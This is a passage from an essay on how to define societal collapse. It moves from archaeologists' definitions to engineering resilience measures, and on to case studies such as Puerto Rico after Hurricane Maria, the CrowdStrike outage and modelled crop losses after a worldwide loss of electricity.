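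Cumming and Peterson also use Byzantium as their example of simplification without collapse. They cite a proposal that the empire deliberately became simpler to survive. If it did so quickly enough, this would seem to be a collapse under Tainter's basic definition but not under theirs, because the empire kept its identity. Tainter himself denies that Byzantium collapsed, because it lost power and territory gradually to neighbouring powers. In his view, collapse can happen only in a power vacuum, where no competitor is strong enough to step in.

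Tainter concludes that no modern country can collapse on its own, because the world has no power vacuums left. A failing country will become part of another state, get support from a major power or an international lender, or make its own people bear the burden of keeping the state going. He therefore expects any future collapse to be global. This was too confident. Somalia lost its central government in 1991, three years after the book came out, and had no effective one for years, yet no neighbour absorbed it. But Tainter's argument still shows that outside help can matter as much to a failing state as it did to Spain's grid.

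The crises in Cuba and North Korea in the 1990s were more like an infrastructure failure than the fall of any ancient empire was. Both countries had relied on cheap energy from the Soviet Union and lost it around 1991. Cumming and Peterson mention both as little-studied economic breakdowns. Cuba went through years of blackouts and food shortages, and North Korea had a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people. The losses in both countries were fast and substantial, but neither state lost its identity, because the same ruling parties stayed in power and kept their armies, police and ministries.

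The result changes if the system in question is an economy running on Soviet fuel, which disappeared permanently within a few years. Whether Cuba collapsed therefore depends on how the system is defined, and someone who says it did may disagree with Tainter about that definition rather than about the facts. Outside help also mattered. Cuba began receiving cheap oil from Venezuela around 2000, which is roughly the kind of help Tainter expected from a larger power. North Korea received food aid, but its people bore much of the burden of keeping the state in place.

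### Collapse for whom?

Cumming and Peterson accept that their approach allows people to call the same event a collapse or a success, depending on the criteria they choose. Some archaeologists go further and argue that collapse is largely a matter of the observer's perspective. Middleton holds that states collapse but civilizations and cultures only change. In 1517, some six centuries after the supposed end of Maya civilization, Spanish sailors saw a Maya town so large that they named it the Great Cairo. About seven million Maya live in the region today. Middleton also considers "sudden" a weasel word, since archaeologists may use it for changes that took decades.

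Middleton (2024), in *Collapse Studies in Archaeology from 2012 to 2023*, reports that apocalyptic accounts of collapse have become less acceptable among specialists. Sharratt (2023), reviewing research on the Americas, agrees that the evidence contradicts stories of apocalypse and disappearance, but warns that overemphasizing continuity can hide how varied and changeable life was afterwards. Tainter (2018) criticizes Middleton's book *Understanding Collapse* for surveying 16 cases without settling on a definition of collapse, which leaves readers unable to tell why those cases were included. Middleton acknowledges that two of them seem not to have been collapses.

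If "civilization" means languages, customs and literature, Middleton is right that it rarely ends when a state does, and it is hard to see how a power failure could end it. But people who worry about infrastructure usually mean the organization that keeps cities fed, hospitals open and laws in force, and that can stop working. Middleton also lists systems among the things people describe as collapsing, such as the network of states that traded around the eastern Mediterranean in the Late Bronze Age. A ruler in that network who depended on income from a distant partner could lose power because the partner stopped buying. This dependence is probably the closest ancient parallel to a modern supply chain.

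Luke Kemp, the lead author of *Climate Endgame*, makes a different form of the objection in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He argues that historians have seen collapse from the viewpoint of the elites who left most of the records. Many early states relied on taking grain, taxes and labour from farmers, and gave them little in return. When such a state fell, many of the farmers were better off. Kemp points to skeletons suggesting that people became taller and healthier after some Bronze Age collapses.

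Height is ambiguous evidence, because people might also grow taller when sparser populations and reduced trade limit the spread of disease. Kemp also doesn't claim that every collapse was a relief. When the Western Roman Empire broke up, many people suffered because they had come to depend on specialized goods from distant provinces. But the basic point is hard to dismiss, and Tainter made a similar one in 1988. If a state takes more from its people than it gives them, losing it can be a sensible way to economize. Tainter thought collapse might be a clear disaster only for people who could not produce their own food.

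Those people are now most of humanity. More than half of the world's population lives in towns and cities, and even farmers in industrial countries need diesel, fertilizer and electricity. A Roman peasant could draw water from the same well after the last emperor had gone, but a family on the twentieth floor of an apartment block has no water once the pumps stop, and can't grow enough food on a balcony to live on. The objection and the reply don't really conflict on this point, since Kemp accepts that a modern collapse would probably be far worse than most ancient ones, partly because the global economy has no easy way back to a simpler form.

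Dependence on infrastructure makes its loss more severe, but a government might keep functioning through terrible losses, as North Korea's did.

### A failure repaired within a year

Under most of these definitions, a failure that engineers repair within a year would not be a collapse, even if it killed a great many people. Diamond requires a collapse to last for an extended time. Cumming and Peterson require consequences that outlast a generation, and state that a quick recovery from a disturbance means there was no collapse.

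Tainter's definition is less clear on this point because it limits how long the loss can take but not how long society must remain at the lower level. One of his illustrations lasted only weeks. In 1918, Allied troops arriving in Istanbul found that the civil authorities had abandoned their duties about three weeks earlier. Electricity was intermittent, the trams and railways had stopped, the water was unsafe, bodies lay in the side streets, and much of the police force was living on blackmail. Although this resembled the end of a society, there was no power vacuum because an occupying army had arrived. Tainter treats the Ottoman Empire, like Byzantium, as a case of slow disintegration rather than collapse.

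Hanson's definition has no minimum duration, so it could count a failure as a collapse even if it was repaired within a year. If a small software fault stopped payments around the world for months, the loss of output would be far out of proportion to the fault. The hypothetical $12 trillion outage might qualify, even though it was completely repaired.

Cumming and Peterson's wording also allows people to judge the same event differently. A year-long blackout would last much longer than the typical dynamics of a power grid, so someone studying the grid might call it a collapse, while someone studying the country would not.

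All of this assumes that the society recovers when the service does. If a year without power and piped water emptied the cities and dissolved the state, engineers, perhaps from abroad, could restore the grid and still find few factories, offices or households ready to use it. The collapse would then continue after the outage had ended.

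## What engineers mean by recovery

Engineering research has precise ways to score how a system gets through a failure. Most start from the performance curve, a plot of how well the system works over time. These measures work well for comparing failures that end, but they don't show whether a failure will end or specify what the system has to return to. If engineers restored a grid after its country had collapsed, many of these measures would show a full recovery because the service was working again.

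### The area above the curve

Engineers write the curve as *Q*(*t*), the percentage of normal service that is working at time *t*. Bruneau and colleagues (2003), who studied how communities cope with earthquakes, measured the loss as the area between this curve and the 100 percent line. *Quantitative evaluation of consecutive resilience cycles in stock market performance* (2019) gives their formula as

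*R* = ∫ (100 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*, from *t*₀ to *t*₁,

where *t*₀ is the start of the failure and *t*₁ the end of the recovery. A larger *R* means a greater loss. When service drops at once and then climbs back in a straight line, the area is a triangle, so engineers call this model the resilience triangle.

Suppose an earthquake cuts a city's water supply by 80 percent, and crews restore it at a steady rate over 10 days. The area under a graph of the loss over time is half of 80 × 10, or 400 percent-days, the same as four days with no water. A constant 4 percent loss over 100 days also comes to 400 percent-days, as does a permanent 80 percent loss if the analyst stops counting after five days.

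The last score is not strictly valid, since a permanent loss has no *t*₁. Analysts can avoid this by choosing a fixed period in advance. *Distribution Systems Hardening against Natural Disasters* (2017) does so with a "restoration time horizon" and interprets the lost area as aggregate harm. Ouyang and Dueñas-Osorio (2012) also use a fixed period, but divide the area under the actual curve by the area under a target curve, so a system that loses nothing scores 1. By this measure, over 100 days, the first two failures would both score 0.96 and the permanent loss would score 0.2.

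A fixed period therefore distinguishes the permanent loss from the other two failures, but not from a long delay. The table adds a fourth failure, in which repairs don't begin until day 101.

| Failure | Loss after 5 days | After 10 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent loss, repaired steadily over 10 days | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| 4 percent loss lasting 100 days | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| Permanent 80 percent loss | 400 | 800 | 8,000 |
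| 80 percent loss, repairs begin on day 101 | 400 | 800 | 8,000 |

A longer period would distinguish the last two rows, but a repair that began even later would cause the same problem. The integral measures the loss during a recovery that has happened or that someone has assumed. Whether a recovery will happen depends on crews, parts and fuel, which the graph doesn't show.

Engineers also have other measures, which *Causal resilience curves* (2023), a study of metro disruptions, sorts into magnitudes, durations, areas and rates. The magnitudes include the level of service after restoration, so a permanent loss would eventually show up there. Durations are harder to apply to a permanent loss. One measure in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) is the time from the start of the degraded state until the system enters its recovery stage,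 which a system that never recovers doesn't reach. *Network resilience* (2020) describes a measure of the probability that the loss and the time to full recovery both stay within acceptable limits. A failure that never ends would exceed the time limit, but so would a recovery that came one day late.

The area is still a useful measure for ordinary planning. A utility choosing between stronger pylons and more repair crews can estimate how much area each would save. Curve-based measures remain standard, and *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) finds that most measures for whole energy systems relate closely to the curve.

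A single curve also covers only one event. Halekotte, Mentges and Lichte (2024), in *Do we practice what we preach?*, note that researchers use "resilience" for a capacity the system has, for the process of responding, and for the outcome. Most say they mean the capacity, but many then measure the outcome of one disruption. If a flood never gets over the dikes, the curve gives no information about the pumps behind them, though what happens in the next flood might depend on those pumps. Halekotte and colleagues therefore recommend using many curves, from different kinds and sizes of disruption.

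A disruption can also damage a system's capacity to recover, for example by destroying backup equipment. Two grids could both be back at 100 percent performance even though one has used up its spare transformers and the other has a warehouse full of them. For this reason, "performance curve" is a better name than the more common "resilience curve". *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends it because the vertical axis usually shows performance, not resilience.

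### Returning to one state or moving to another

The idea that a system might settle into a different state comes mainly from ecology. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) describes fish stocks in the Great Lakes that fell suddenly after years of heavy fishing. Fishing then eased, but the lake herring of Lake Erie and the whitefish of Lake Huron showed no sign of returning to their earlier numbers. Worsening water quality doesn't easily explain the herring's decline, which came in the early 1920s, before most of the deterioration. Holling concluded that fishing had probably moved these populations from one self-sustaining state to another.

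Grazing land in the western United States shows how a new state can sustain itself. Overgrazing and fire prevention let shrubs and trees spread into the grass. A 17-year experiment found that once the trees were big and dense enough to take most of the moisture, removing the cattle did not bring the grass back, and someone had to remove the trees.

Holling used these cases to separate two properties. Stability is a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and the faster it returns, the more stable it is. Resilience is the ability to absorb disturbance while keeping the same relationships between the system's parts. In the later *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996), Holling renamed stability "engineering resilience" and resilience "ecological resilience", which he measured by the size of the shock a system can take before it changes state.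 For a ball in a valley, engineering resilience is how quickly the ball rolls back after a push, and ecological resilience is how hard a push it takes to send the ball over the ridge.

A system can recover quickly from small disturbances and still be vulnerable to a large one. In eastern Canada in the 1950s and 1960s, foresters sprayed insecticide against the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that kills fir trees. The spraying kept the pulp mills supplied, but it left large areas of similar forest exposed to a worse outbreak than any seen before. By analogy, a grid that recovers within minutes from every small fault might still be close to a failure it can't recover from, and engineers couldn't tell this from its record of quick recoveries.

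Unlike a fish population, a damaged grid always needs people to repair it, even after a minor fault, and there are usually people who badly want it back. So a grid's failure to restart by itself doesn't show that it has moved to another stable state. A better parallel would be a failure that stops people from making repairs, such as a blackout that drives out a city's residents, including the repair crews and the customers who paid for the power. USGS's *Ecological resilience* (2016) gives a human example, a thriving city that turns into a poverty trap, and adds that such a change is often obvious afterward but hard to predict.

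One of Holling's caveats may matter more for infrastructure than the main idea. Some badly disturbed ecosystems had recovered fully, but mostly in open systems, where species could return from elsewhere. Spain's grid was open in this sense because it had foreign connections, but in a worldwide failure no help could come from outside. This is only an analogy, and Holling admitted that the sample of ecosystems was biased.

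### Woods and the ability to stretch

David Woods, a systems engineer who studies how people handle surprises, found so many uses of "resilience" that they needed sorting. Woods (2015), in *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering*, groups them into four:

- rebound, meaning a return to equilibrium after a trauma
- robustness, which roughly means withstanding a wider range of disturbances
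- graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch when a surprise pushes a system past its limits
- the ability to keep adapting to new surprises as conditions change, which depends on how a network is built

Bruneau's area mainly measures the first two, since a robust system loses little performance and one that rebounds regains it quickly. The third is about what happens when the plan no longer fits the situation. The Madrid data centre is a small example. It stayed up because staff found fuel outside the normal arrangements, in their own cars, and were free to use it to run the generator.

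The opposite is brittleness, a sudden fall in performance once events pass the system's limits. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), Woods describes three ways systems become brittle. They can run out of responses as problems multiply. Groups can work at cross-purposes, each doing something sensible for itself that makes the overall situation worse. (If every hospital in a blacked-out region hoarded generator fuel, the water pumps might stop.) Or an organization can stick to an old approach despite new evidence against it, as NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

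On this view, one should measure how much of its room for manoeuvre a system has already used up. Woods calls the point where none is left "saturation". A system can be close to saturation even when its performance curve looks healthy. A hospital might treat every patient on the fifth day of a blackout, and so score 100 percent, while its staff have barely slept and its fuel will last only until evening.

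Woods (2018) argues that the capacity to change plans has to exist before anyone needs it. Some companies that run large computer systems practise by deliberately causing small failures, even in busy periods, and then studying how people responded. Nobody can do the same with a continent's power supply. The evidence for graceful extensibility comes mostly from case studies of hospitals, military history and digital services, where the people adapting usually had a working society around them.

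### Which state counts as recovered

The obvious standard for recovery is a return to the old level of service. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) refines this into four grades for a repaired system: worse than old, the same as old, as good as new, or better than new. These grades are more informative than a yes or no, but "worse than old" could describe either a grid with slightly more faults than before or one that works for two hours a day.

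The old level can also be too low a standard. By this test, Cuba's grid recovered in August 2026, when it returned to a supply that had been inadequate before the failure. In other cases the old level would be too high a standard, or irrelevant. If a storm destroys a region's telephone lines and everyone switches to mobile phones, the performance curve for landlines stays at zero permanently, but people can still make calls. Allen, Angeler and colleagues (2019) point out in *Resilience reconciled* that recovery targets often become obsolete in a quickly changing world.

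A system can also regain its old service without regaining its old resilience. *Resilience* (2026) gives the example of the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, whose trains still run even though the network has lost much of its resilience. Restoring the network to its earlier condition may take more than ten years.

Another standard is whether essential functions are working. If a grid has only 20 percent of its normal power but sends it to water pumps, hospitals and cold stores, the curve for electricity shows a disaster while the curve for drinking water may look almost normal. The choice of what to plot therefore largely determines whether the system appears to have recovered. Plotting the share of demand that the grid meets can even give an absurd result, because a grid running at half its old output could score 100 percent if half the population died or left.

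The most generous standard accepts a different system if it serves people as well as the old one did. Village generators might replace a national grid, for example. But it is hard to decide which people the new system has to serve. Allen and colleagues note that levees can protect one riverside town while making floods worse downstream, and that people would like to escape some very resilient conditions, such as dictatorships and poverty traps. Private generators might suit the families who could afford them and leave everyone else without electricity.

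Essential functions are probably the best test of collapse, provided they reach most of the people who survive, counted against the population before the failure so that deaths don't improve the score. The society must also be able to keep those functions going. A city that lives on emergency food shipments hasn't yet recovered the capacity to feed itself, whether by farming or by trade. The functions don't have to depend on the old equipment. Cumming and Peterson's identity condition covers the separate question of whether the result is still the same society.

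### Testing recovery instead of assuming it

Allen and colleagues object that the usual picture of a drop followed by a climb could lead people to think that every system recovers given enough time. They consider this belief dangerous because it suggests that we can badly damage a system and then wait for it to recover. A lake that has turned from clear to murky, for example, rarely clears without a lot of work.

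The objection is fairer to the picture than to the mathematics. *Q*(*t*) doesn't have to rise again after a failure, and an engineer can plot a service that levels off at 60 percent. The assumption of recovery enters in other ways. Bruneau's integral needs an end date, and modellers may include a repair schedule that assumes crews are available to carry it out. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) calls the resilience triangle simplistic and notes that there are few curves from real events, since quantitative studies usually rely on simulated ones. Even the real curves come mostly from places where someone was able to make repairs.

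One possible remedy is stress testing, in which engineers subject a system, or more often a model of it, to extreme conditions to find out where it breaks. *A scoping review and stress testing framework for High Impact Low Probability (HILP) events* (Cheshomi, Aydin and Comes, 2026) examined 72 stress testing studies to see how well they suited rare disasters with very large effects. All 47 studies that dealt with resilience looked at how well the system absorbed the shock. Eleven paired this with recovery, and only three covered preparation, absorption, recovery and adaptation together. The reviewers suggest that studies focus on absorption partly because it is easier to simulate than recovery, which depends on institutions and organizations that are hard to model.

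The review also found that 66 of the 72 studies tested one sector at a time. Such tests can't show how repairs stall when a power company needs the telephone network and the network needs power. Forty-two studies covered only physical systems and left out the organizations that would have to make the repairs.

Cheshomi and colleagues propose a framework that covers several sectors, doesn't depend on a particular hazard, and treats recovery as something to test. This is the right answer to the objection, but so far it is only a design for tests, so nobody can use it yet to say whether a very large failure would be repairable.

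Newer tests cover more than one sector. *Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (2026) uses the severity of recorded American outages from 2015 to 2023 to set how much of a model network fails at the start. The failures begin in clusters, as they would in a storm, and the model follows them through a standard 118-node test grid and the communications network linked to it. The test shows how far a failure spreads and how much of the two networks can still operate. This is a good way to study the drop in the curve. Studying the climb would also require modeling repairs, and past American outages are a poor guide to repairs made without outside help.

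Another method is the reverse stress test, which banks already use. Analysts choose an unacceptable outcome and search for combinations of events that would produce it. *Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience* (2025) applies the method to supply chains. For a power grid, the chosen outcome could be a failed recovery, in which crews can't restore essential services within a year. The search wouldn't by itself show how likely each combination was, and it could find only combinations that depend on links someone had thought to include in the model.

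## Breadth and duration: how wide and how long a failure must be

Almost every recovery that engineers have recorded depended on repair crews, parts, energy and money from places where things still worked. A wider failure leaves fewer places able to send help, so it can last longer as well as hurt more people.

The breadth of a failure depends on how much territory it reaches, how many sectors it disables (such as power, water and telecoms), and how many essential functions it interrupts (such as the supply of drinking water and food, medical care and payments). Sectors and functions often fail together, but not always. When a city's waterworks stop, people can still drink if tankers bring water, while a power failure alone can stop nearly every function.

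### A worldwide failure and an island failure

On 19 July 2024, the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its security software. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that the software expected 20 input fields and got 21, so it read memory outside its proper range and crashed the computer. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to businesses that run critical services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some factories and ports briefly shut down. The disruption reached dozens of industries in dozens of countries.

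Tully and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses for signs of ransomware attacks, so they could measure this outage too. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Some of the lost services were used directly in patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. About 58 percent of the hospital services recovered within six hours, and about 8 percent took more than 48 hours. The internet scans detect only whether a system responds from outside, so some hospitals may have kept working on internal backups. By 29 July, about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again, within their normal weekly variation.

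The repair was quick, even though somebody had to reach each crashed computer and fix it by hand. People could do this because they had electricity, open roads and working phones. Microsoft also assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and worked on solutions with Google and Amazon. The failure affected a very wide territory and a fairly wide range of sectors, but in most places it interrupted essential functions only briefly.

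Puerto Rico's failure in 2017 was the reverse, affecting a small territory but almost every sector and function. Hurricane Maria struck in September, two weeks after Hurricane Irma, and the two storms shut down the island's entire grid. All 3.3 million residents lost power, according to GAO's *2017 Hurricane Season* (2019), a report from the US government's audit office. Maria also stopped the water systems, knocked out 95 percent of mobile phone sites and left only 400 of the island's 16,700 miles of road open, according to FEMA's *Puerto Rico One Year After Hurricanes Irma and María* (2018).

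Restoring power to every customer whose building could safely receive it took about 11 months. FEMA reports that 65 percent of customers had power after 90 days, around mid-December. The utility's figures, published by GAO, begin at 58 percent on 3 January. The utility couldn't estimate the number before then, so FEMA's figure is probably less reliable.

Water and phone service came back sooner than electricity. After 60 days, 91 percent of water service and 96 percent of mobile sites were working, but only about half of customers had electricity. Generators probably explain much of the difference. The US Army Corps of Engineers installed more than 2,300 of them at critical facilities, compared with a previous record of 310 after Hurricane Katrina.

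The island could not have managed this alone. Its power company was insolvent, with about $9 billion in debt, and the island had few if any spare materials. The company's workers were hurricane victims too. At the peak in February 2018, about half of the people repairing the lines worked for the Corps or its contractors, and others came from mainland utilities, including some in New York. By July, FEMA had committed about $3.2 billion to restoring electricity. Some help was slow to arrive, partly because the power company waited about six weeks to formally ask mainland utilities for crews.

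Puerto Rico's government estimates that Hurricane Maria and its aftermath killed 2,975 people. The failure was severe, but the territory kept its government and the mainland kept sending supplies. People could also leave, and more did afterward.

### Who is left to help

American power companies have agreements to lend each other crews and equipment after a disaster. According to GAO, the borrowed crews come from parts of the country that have escaped major outages. The main reason to think a very wide failure would be worse than many local ones in different years is that places blacked out at the same time have to share the available crews.

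Some simple arithmetic shows how quickly the help runs short. If a share *f* of the population is in the failed area, there are

(1 − *f*) / *f*

people outside it for each person inside. When 1 percent of people are affected, each has 99 potential helpers. At 10 percent there are nine, at 50 percent there is one, and at 90 percent nine affected people share a single helper. The ratio is crude, because a million willing volunteers can't replace one transformer factory. But it does show that help starts to thin out long before it disappears.

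Puerto Rico had about 1 percent of the US population, and the CrowdStrike update hit less than 1 percent of Windows machines. As a share of the larger system, the worldwide failure was no wider than Puerto Rico's. It reached dozens of countries, but nearly everything around each crashed computer still worked. The number of countries affected is therefore a poor guide to breadth. It is more useful to ask how much capacity to help remains and whether help can reach the places that need it.

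The 2017 hurricane season is good evidence that overlapping disasters reduce outside help. Texas, Florida and Puerto Rico were all rebuilding their grids after hurricanes, so utilities were competing for the same materials, and some items were available only as factories made them. Shortages in the US Virgin Islands, which had also lost power, got worse once repairs began in Puerto Rico. Time reported that FEMA's warehouse in Puerto Rico had no cots or tarpaulins left when Hurricane Maria arrived, because a storm two weeks earlier had used up its limited stock. In its own review, FEMA (2018) acknowledged that the scale and rapid succession of the disasters had stretched its capacities. Most of the United States was still working normally, so we can't learn from the 2017 season what happens when there is no outside help.

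*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) addresses that larger case. It compares losing a tenth of the world's industry with losing all of it, and expresses the harm as a percentage reduction in humanity's long-term potential. The figures are judgements, because nobody can measure that quantity. Sandberg's average estimates were 0.4 percent for the smaller loss and 7 percent for the total one, so ten times the loss would do about 17 times the harm. He also expected preparation to work better in the smaller disaster because outside aid would be available.

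Their other set of estimates hardly supports the idea. It puts the harm at 13 percent for the smaller loss and 16 percent for the total one, but the first figure comes from a survey of researchers about a 10 percent food shortfall, and the second from a poll of a conference audience about losing all industry. The comparison is therefore weak evidence either way, and the practical argument about crews and parts is more convincing than either set of numbers.

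Working neighbours don't guarantee help. Denkenberger and colleagues are unsure whether countries outside a failed region would help it, do nothing or conquer it. Puerto Rico had a legal claim on federal money that a foreign country would not have had. But working neighbours at least make outside help possible, and in one model, described in the next section, that help removes a trap that would otherwise block recovery.

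### Duration and what people have in store

The length of an outage is a poor measure of how long people go without a function, because they don't need every service continuously. A household with a week's supply of water can live through a week without running water. If an outage lasts *D* days and a function has a buffer of *B* days, people go without it for *D* − *B* days, or not at all if the buffer outlasts the outage.

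Buffers range from hours to about a year. The longest in the table below come from *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023), which models farming after a worldwide loss of electricity.

| Buffer | How long it lasts | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Backup power for mobile data | About 2 hours | Spanish blackout, 2025 |
| Backup power for mobile calls | About 4 hours | Spanish blackout, 2025 |
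| Emergency power on livestock farms | Usually 24 hours | German parliamentary study |
| Emergency power in food warehouses | Rarely more than 2 days | German parliamentary study |
| Hospital supplies, including generator fuel | 96 hours | Planning period for accredited US hospitals |
| Drinking water stored at home | Several days | US government advice to households |
| World food reserves | 4 to 7 months | Moersdorf and colleagues |
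| Diesel for farm machinery | About a year | Moersdorf and colleagues |

The hospital and household figures are weaker than the others because they describe what people should plan for. An accredited hospital must plan for 96 hours without outside support but doesn't have to keep 96 hours of fuel on site. Many households store no water.

Because the buffers differ so much, harm rises in steps. In an area like the one in Spain, people may still be able to call an ambulance three hours into a blackout but not five hours in. Another two hours might change very little. Over the next few days, warehouses warm up, hospitals run short of fuel and households run out of water. If people get through that period, the next large step may come months later, when the stored food runs out. A performance curve for electricity would show none of these steps because it would stay at zero throughout.

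The steps don't come at fixed times, because buffers depend on one another. In Spain, traffic delays caused some generators to run out of fuel. Rationing can also make a stock last longer, and panic buying can empty a shop in an afternoon. The figure for food is a world average, and several months of grain in one country's silos won't feed a city in another if no ship can carry it.

Puerto Rico was without full power for longer than the world's food reserves would last, but it didn't run out of food, because planes and ships kept bringing more. FEMA calls the airlift the longest sustained domestic air mission of food and water in US history. Outside help can refill stocks as well as make repairs, so a region with enough of it can survive an outage many times longer than its stocks would last. In a worldwide failure, nobody could refill those stocks, so even a much shorter outage could be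 disastrous.

Moersdorf and colleagues report that a large power transformer, which often has to be custom-made, currently takes 12 to 24 months to produce, even with the factories working. That is at least five months longer than the food reserves would last. This delay applies only to a failure that destroys many transformers. If the equipment survives, engineers might restore much of the power before the food runs out.

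Even the end of an outage can be hard to date. Puerto Rico's 11-month outage ended in August 2018, but residents still lose power more often than people in any US state, according to GAO's *Puerto Rico Grid Recovery* (2026). In April 2025 the whole island lost power for almost two days. Federal agencies have committed about $14 billion to rebuilding and modernizing the grid since 2017, but about three quarters of it has not been paid out. The grid is still fragile, and a household without savings or a generator may have very little left to get it through the next failure.

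### Infrastructure the whole world shares

Some facilities matter to so many countries that a failure in one place can have worldwide effects. Kallenborn and Willis (2025), in *Globally Critical Infrastructure*, define such infrastructure as systems and assets whose loss would have "a debilitating impact on numerous countries across multiple geographic regions". They argue that it needs its own term because governments usually identify critical infrastructure country by country, and a country that depends on a foreign canal or factory may have no legal power over how the owner protects it.

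Some infrastructure, such as undersea cables and the SWIFT network that carries messages between banks, is globally critical because it connects the world. Other systems are critical because they provide a service that is hard to replace, such as the Svalbard seed vault in Norway, which stores spare seeds from tens of thousands of food crops. Others are chokepoints, such as the Suez Canal and Taiwan's chip industry, where a single company makes 92 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors.

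In March 2021 the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal for six days, holding up an estimated $9.6 billion of trade a day. Ships could still go around Africa, though at greater cost and with delays. The effects were worldwide, but the blockage was far from a collapse because it affected one route in one sector, and no country lost its water supply or hospitals as a result.

Kallenborn and Willis consider intensity and duration as well as territory when deciding what is critical, and point out that each factor changes the importance of the others. A complete GPS outage lasting a fraction of a second might not matter, while a permanent 25 percent cut in the capacity of the Suez or Panama Canal could do immense economic damage. They leave the exact thresholds to policymakers because people value the possible losses differently. This is reasonable when deciding what to protect, but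 it means that a "globally critical" failure is only one that could badly hurt many countries, and that harm could still fall well short of collapse.

### If the electricity failed everywhere

Researchers use a separate term, global catastrophic infrastructure loss, for a sudden worldwide breakdown of the infrastructure that supports the food system. This has never happened. In the scenario, electricity would fail first across the world, stopping most industry and machinery. It is the clearest example of a failure that would be extreme on all three axes of breadth.

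Moersdorf and colleagues list four main possible causes:

- nuclear weapons exploding high in the atmosphere, which would send out a pulse that damages electronics
- a solar storm strong enough to destroy large transformers
- coordinated cyberattacks on many grids
- a pandemic much deadlier than Covid-19, which would keep workers away from power stations and other essential sites

Most of these causes would be more likely to produce a regional failure than a worldwide one. One high-altitude explosion could affect the whole of the mainland United States, but a worldwide failure would take several. Solar storms also tend to affect particular regions unless they are extremely strong. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group that includes several of the paper's authors, writes in *How catastrophes impact access to food* that storms like the Carrington Event of 1859,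 which damaged telegraph lines, are unlikely to cause a global loss directly. It also warns that cyberattacks are a growing risk as AI becomes more powerful, though attacks so far have been comparatively small.

Denkenberger and colleagues report two sets of estimates, which put the average chance of a near-total loss of industry at 0.3 percent and 0.09 percent a year. They knew of no quantitative estimates for several of the causes, including a global cyberattack, so these figures are also based mostly on judgement.

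To estimate what such a loss would do to food, Moersdorf and colleagues used a statistical model of wheat, corn, rice and soybeans, which provide 57 percent of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres wide at the equator and compared yields with the inputs that farmers use. For each crop, the expected yield *μ* follows the formula

ln *μ* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*ₚ*x*ₚ.

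Each *x* is one of the conditions in a cell, such as nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, or the climate and soil. Each *β* measures how strongly that condition is linked to yield. Because the formula uses a logarithm, a given change in an input multiplies the predicted yield by the same factor whatever the other conditions are. Removing machinery, for example, cuts the predicted soybean yield by 36 percent. The researchers estimated the *β* values from today's farms, then reduced the inputs to disaster levels and calculated the new yields.

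The scenario has two phases. In the first year, farmers still have enough fuel to run their machinery but only about a tenth of their usual fertilizer and pesticides, and irrigation that relies on powered pumps has stopped. People have slaughtered most livestock for food, keeping cattle mainly to pull ploughs, so there is also less manure. From the second year, the stocks of fuel, fertilizer and pesticides are gone.

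| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 30 percent | 48 percent |
| Rice | 32 percent | 35 percent |
| Soybeans | 15 percent | 42 percent |
| Wheat | 37 percent | 48 percent |

Soybeans do best in the first year because they can take nitrogen from the air, but their yields fall much more once the machinery stops. Losses also vary widely by region. In North America and Oceania, yields fall by about 30 percent in the first year and almost 48 percent afterwards. Moersdorf and colleagues expect losses of up to 75 percent in heavily industrialized farming areas such as Central Europe. In Africa, yields fall by only about 26 percent on average, with little change between the phases, because many farmers there already use few industrial inputs.

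This last result complicates the idea that a worldwide failure leaves no outside help, because the least industrialized regions might be best placed to send some. But they also tend to produce less food to begin with, and the African data are so poor that the researchers had to leave out many of the continent's cells when fitting the model.

The first-year results depend heavily on the fuel assumption. The model includes about 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent in stored diesel, and farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so the diesel would last about 16 months if farmers got all of it. But heavy lorries and many backup generators also run on diesel, so someone would have to ration it strictly and get it to the right farms. The researchers set aside the stored petrol for critical transport, but that would help only if enough suitable vehicles could use it.

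A more basic problem is that the method compares farms that exist today, and those with more fertilizer may also have better seeds or more experienced farmers. The model predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides, a surprising result that the researchers think may come from problems with the data. They also had no suitable data on seed supply, crop varieties or farmers' knowledge of older methods. Most of the missing factors would probably make the losses worse. An earlier estimate, based on preindustrial farming, put the fall at 60 percent.

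If crop yields fell by half, half the world wouldn't necessarily starve, because people could eat much of the corn and soy now fed to animals. Denkenberger and colleagues think preindustrial yields could feed everyone, but many people live far from the food, and losing industry would make it much harder to transport. They suggest adapting ships to use wind power and having animals pull vehicles. These ideas might work, but somebody would have to organize them over very large areas without normal communications.

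The crop model can't show whether that would happen, because Moersdorf and colleagues assume that society stays organized enough for some transport to continue, farmers to receive supplies and food to reach people. Their results are useful evidence of how much food farmers might grow, but not of whether governments, trade and law would last long enough to distribute it.

### Can breadth and duration mark the line?

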